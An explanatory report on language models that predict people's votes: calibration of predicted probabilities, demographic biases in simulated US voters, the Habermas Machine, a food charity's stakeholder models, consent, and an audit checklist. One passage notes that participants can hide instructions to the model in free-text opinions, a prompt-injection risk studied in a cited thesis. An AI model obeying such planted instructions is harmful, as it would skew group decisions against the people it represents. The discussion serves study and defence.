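Most models produce a probability for each choice. A developer can count each person as a vote for their more likely option, or add up the probabilities. Suppose 60 people each have a 55% chance of choosing A over B, and 40 people each have a 10% chance. With the first method, A wins 60 to 40. With the second, A gets an expected 33 + 4 = 37 votes and loses 37 to 63. The second count is right if the probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that people given a 55% chance of choosing A do so 55% of the time.

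Adding probabilities also works better when a developer combines several models, or several runs of one model. Averaging their probabilities also averages the shares they predict for the group, so by the lemma from *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* mentioned earlier, the combined error can't be larger than the largest separate error.

The guarantee doesn't hold when runs are combined by majority vote. Suppose 60% of a group votes Democratic, and each run of a model independently predicts a Democratic vote for each member with a probability of 0.6. Each run then gets the group's share about right. But with enough runs, the majority prediction for every member is Democratic, so the group's predicted share is 100%, which is 40 points too high.

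In the election data, the two ways of counting differed by at most 1.5 points for any group, because the models' answers rarely changed between runs. Claude gave the same answer in all five runs for more than 99% of respondents, but it was wrong about roughly one respondent in six. The frequency of an answer across runs was therefore a very poor measure of how likely it was to be right. Developers have to calibrate the probabilities against real choices before they can benefit from adding them.

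### Language models as stand-ins for US voters

The election test used American National Election Studies survey data for 2012, 2016 and 2020, covering 10,912 respondents who reported voting for one of the two main candidates. A language model predicted each respondent's vote from six facts: race or ethnicity, gender, age, education, ideology and attention to politics. The researchers tested Claude and a much smaller open-weight model, Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows Claude's results, with a minus sign where it predicted too few Democratic votes.

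| | 2012 | 2016 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual accuracy | 82% | 83% | 85% |
| Error in the total share (size only) | 2.6 points | 0.1 points | 3.1 points |
| Error among men | −8.5 | −9.4 | −10.6 |
| Error among women | +3.3 | +8.6 | +3.5 |
| Error among people with at most a high school education | −4.7 | −7.6 | −10.8 |

Claude exaggerated real differences, predicting a gap between men and women about three times as large as the reported one. Llama erred in the same direction. The largest error for any racial group in 2020 was for Native Americans. Both models overestimated their Democratic share by about 14 points, though the group had only 89 respondents.

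To find the cause, the researchers varied the facts they gave the models. Given only a person's gender, Claude assigned all men to one candidate and all women to the other. When it received every fact except gender, its largest gender error in 2020 fell from 10.7 to 6.2 points. Leaving out education cut the largest error between education groups from 10.9 to 3.9 points. Neither omission significantly lowered accuracy in predicting individual votes.

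Developers shouldn't necessarily remove every sensitive fact. When race was removed, Claude's average error across racial groups rose from 4.3 to 6.1 points, and its predicted Democratic share for Black voters went from within a point of the truth to 18.5 points too low. Asking Claude to be fair also failed. When the researchers told it to avoid under-representing the preferences of each voter's racial or ethnic community, its largest error for any racial group in 2020 rose from 12.4 to 25.8 points. Accuracy barely changed, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

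This test is easier than a real forecast because all three elections were over before either model was trained, but harder because the models were given none of a person's earlier choices. The benchmark is the votes people reported in a survey, and it leaves out everyone who didn't vote.

Random errors matter less, because they mostly cancel out when votes are aggregated. According to *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, Majumdar and colleagues found that language models' choices matched human choices more often collectively than individually.

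### Predicting from a small sample

Predictions have to do better than asking a random sample of people and ignoring everyone else. Gudiño-Rosero made this comparison with 267 Brazilian volunteers, who had made 8,719 choices between pairs of policy proposals. The work first appeared in 2024 and used models of that time, such as GPT-3.5.

A proposal's win rate is the share of its comparisons that it won. Gudiño-Rosero calculated win rates from a random sample of the volunteers, with and without predictions for some of the others, and correlated them with the win rates from all 267. With 5% of the volunteers (about 13 people), the sample alone explained about 30% of the variation in the real win rates, and adding predictions raised this to about 75%. With 25% of the volunteers, predictions added only 7 to 10 percentage points, and above roughly 30% (80 people), the sample did as well without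 them.

The predictions helped even though the best model got only 77% of individual choices right, which is encouraging for a developer who can reach very few people. But a developer who can afford to ask 80 people doesn't need the predictions and can avoid their biases. All six models predicted liberals better than conservatives and centrists, and graduates better than people without a degree, even after Gudiño-Rosero balanced the training data. The correlation also covers all 67 proposals, so it can be high even when the top two are in the wrong order. A system that funds only the winning proposal needs a separate test of whether it picks the right one.

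### The Habermas Machine

The best-known system that combines predicted and real votes is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in 2024. It helps small groups find common ground on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each member writes a short opinion, and a language model drafts possible group statements. A second model uses each member's opinion to predict how that member would rank the drafts. The Schulze rule then picks a winner from the predicted rankings.

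According to *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026), the system runs a predicted election among 16 drafts and keeps only the winner. It does this four times, and the members themselves then rank the four winners in a real vote, again under the Schulze rule. They then write critiques of the chosen statement, and the system produces revised versions and tests them in the same way.

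*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% of participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) reviews the original experiments. When the team removed parts of the system one at a time, the predicted election mattered most for how highly groups endorsed the statements. This is good evidence that predicted ballots can pick out statements people like, but it doesn't show that the members would have chosen the predicted winner from among the 16 drafts.

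The real vote exposes some prediction errors, but only those about the four finalists. The Schulze method compares drafts by pairwise majority, so prediction errors in the first stage can reverse a clear majority and keep members from ever seeing the draft they would have preferred. Adding one or two randomly chosen rejected drafts to the final ballot would show how often this happens.

Later work has raised other doubts. The first-round statements reflected majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, but those produced after the critiques gave minorities extra weight. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* asks what a vote among 16 drafts can guarantee when the number of possible statements is practically unlimited. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) points out that the system gives participants no information about the issue, so it suits people who are already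 informed. Because participants write their opinions as free text, they can also hide instructions to the model in them. Gudiño-Rosero's thesis studies such attacks, which have no equivalent on a ranked ballot.

The Habermas Machine optimises for consensus, a goal to which Habermas himself might object. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* summarises an argument by Volpe that Habermas did not think deliberation should aim at consensus, so optimising for it may conflict with people's autonomy in reaching their own views. The objection is weaker against systems that return several statements. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) compares the Habermas Machine with one such system, generative social choice, which produces a set of statements that together represent a group's different opinions.

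### How the food charity's stakeholders responded

The food project gives the fullest account of how people react to models that vote on their behalf. Lee and colleagues began with 23 participants, all but one of them white, and 15 completed every individual session. Each of the 15 had two models, one that learned from their pairwise choices and one that followed scoring rules they wrote. Participants then answered 50 new questions, saw every case where a model disagreed with them or with the other model, and chose which model should represent them.

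Ten people chose the learned model and five chose their own rules. For the 14 people with complete results, the learned models correctly predicted an average of 83% of the new answers (range 56% to 94%), and the written rules predicted 78%. The director of a shelter and food pantry chose rules that were 76% accurate over a learned model that was 90% accurate, because he believed that policy should follow from principles and didn't trust his own case-by-case answers.

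The method of asking also affected what people appeared to want. One employee stressed travel time when she compared pairs, because they reminded her of daily operations, but stressed income and poverty when she wrote rules. She eventually chose the model learned from her comparisons over the one based on her rules. Both models reflected her real judgement, but an accuracy score based on pairwise questions favours the model trained on such questions.

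Participants also decided how much each group's vote should count, on average giving the charity's staff 46%, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. Only three employees took part, so each received about 15% of the total vote. An error in one employee's model therefore distorts the result far more than an error in one donor's.

All participants reported that the process made the algorithm and the charity seem fairer and more trustworthy, and nearly all were glad that an employee still made the final choice. One volunteer called the algorithm fair but lost some trust in the charity because its staff gave little weight to the needs she cared about most. She also couldn't tell whether others had put as much thought into their models as she had. The participants were volunteers who had worked with the researchers for up to a year, so their trust doesn't show how an outsider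 would react.

Lee and colleagues then ran the algorithm on 1,760 past donations. The Gini index, which measures inequality from 0 to 100, fell from 68 under the employees' decisions to 42 under the algorithm's. The typical recipient area was poorer, and the median trip fell from 6.15 miles to 5.5. These results are a clear improvement by the charity's own goals. But the stakeholders never voted on those donations, so the test can't show whether they would have chosen the same recipients.

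### Whether a correct prediction carries consent

Even if the models had passed that test perfectly, the stakeholders would still not have voted. Similarly, a bank that correctly predicts that a customer would accept a loan is not allowed to sign the contract for the customer, because the customer has to make the commitment personally.

On the other hand, people delegate decisions all the time. Elected representatives often vote differently from how their supporters would, and are still seen as having authority. A delegate has authority because people appointed it and can dismiss it. Accuracy is a good reason to appoint a model, but it doesn't give the model authority by itself.

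By this standard, the 15 people who inspected two models and chose one came close to giving consent. But the final algorithm used 23 models, including those of eight people who had left before that session. The survey respondents in the election test didn't appoint a model to vote for them. A model built from their demographic facts may be useful as a kind of opinion poll, but its accuracy wouldn't justify using it to cast their ballots. General approval of AI isn't enough either. Gudiño-Rosero cites a 2019 survey of 2,576 people in eight European countries in which 25% favoured letting an AI make important decisions about running their country, but that 25% can't consent for everyone else.

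The case for predicted votes is that the alternative is usually no vote at all, as with the food charity's donations. Tessler and colleagues mention a US public consultation on kidney allocation that led to a better system but took 20 years. *Habermolt* (2026) argues that human attention limits participation even with AI mediators, since people must still read, write and come back. Models could also let people differ from their party on single issues, whereas an election offers them only whole programmes.

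However, a model reflects a person's views only as they were when it was trained. The groups that used the Habermas Machine were less divided afterwards, so some members had changed their minds during the discussion. Models trained before the discussion would have predicted those members' votes from opinions they no longer held. In the food project, one volunteer had treated the size of organisations inconsistently, then decided while writing rules that it shouldn't matter. A model trained only on the volunteer's earlier answers would have kept the inconsistency.

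People may also lose the skill of deciding. While building the models, the charity's staff learned that they disagreed about which sizes of organisation to favour, and that volunteers cared less about travel time than one employee had assumed. People would not learn such things from a system that ran for years on old models. The loss of skill is a conjecture, since none of these projects followed people long enough to measure it.

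The most serious objection is that prediction errors may fall disproportionately on minorities. People can check the models that predict their own votes, but someone who finds a mistake can't tell whether it affects everyone like them. Only group-level tests can show that, and they are least precise for the smallest groups.

Defenders can answer much of this with safeguards. Regular reviews let people correct or replace their models, though those with spare time will do so more often. A veto lets people stop a decision they find unacceptable, but decisions about perishable food also need a quick fallback, such as the next recipient on the list. Asking people again when the predicted result is close focuses their attention where it matters most. In the vote between X and Y, Y's predicted lead of one point would have triggered a real vote.

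Holding real votes only when the predicted result is close would miss cases where the models predict a clear win for the wrong option, so some real votes should be on decisions picked at random. If the food charity held two of these each working day, it would have about 500 a year. If the models had picked the wrong winner in 5% of them, the margin of error on that rate would be about 2 points.

People also need a say in how the votes are combined. In *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, Du (2026) gave three language models the ratings of two users who had to share one choice. In the main cases, one option had the highest total rating and another was best for the less satisfied user. The models picked an option 93–98% of the time when the users hadn't specified who should settle this, but almost always explained the alternatives and asked when the users had reserved the decision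 for themselves. If a developer doesn't specify the rule, the model is therefore likely to make the choice without anyone having agreed to that.

### An audit checklist

1. Before testing, write down which decisions the system covers, the voting rule, each person's weight and who approved them. Set the highest acceptable rate of wrong winners.
2. Hold out real decisions at random. If the system will vote for people who gave no answers, hold out people as well.
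3. Record the predicted result before the real vote, and repeat some real votes to see how much they vary.
4. Report how often the winner was wrong and by how much it really lost, alongside individual accuracy.
5. For each group, report the size and direction of the error with its margin. Include people who often disagree with the majority.
6. Compare the system with a plain random sample of real votes and with current practice.
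7. Calibrate the predicted probabilities, then count the votes both ways. Hold a real vote wherever the winner differs.
8. Refit the models without each personal fact in turn, and check the group errors again.
9. Confirm that everyone with a model has seen it, agreed to its use for these decisions and can change or withdraw it. Remove the models of people who haven't agreed.
10. Once the system is running, hold real votes on close results and on a random share of the rest. Suspend automatic decisions if wrong winners exceed the limit, and repeat the audit whenever the models, the options or the people change.
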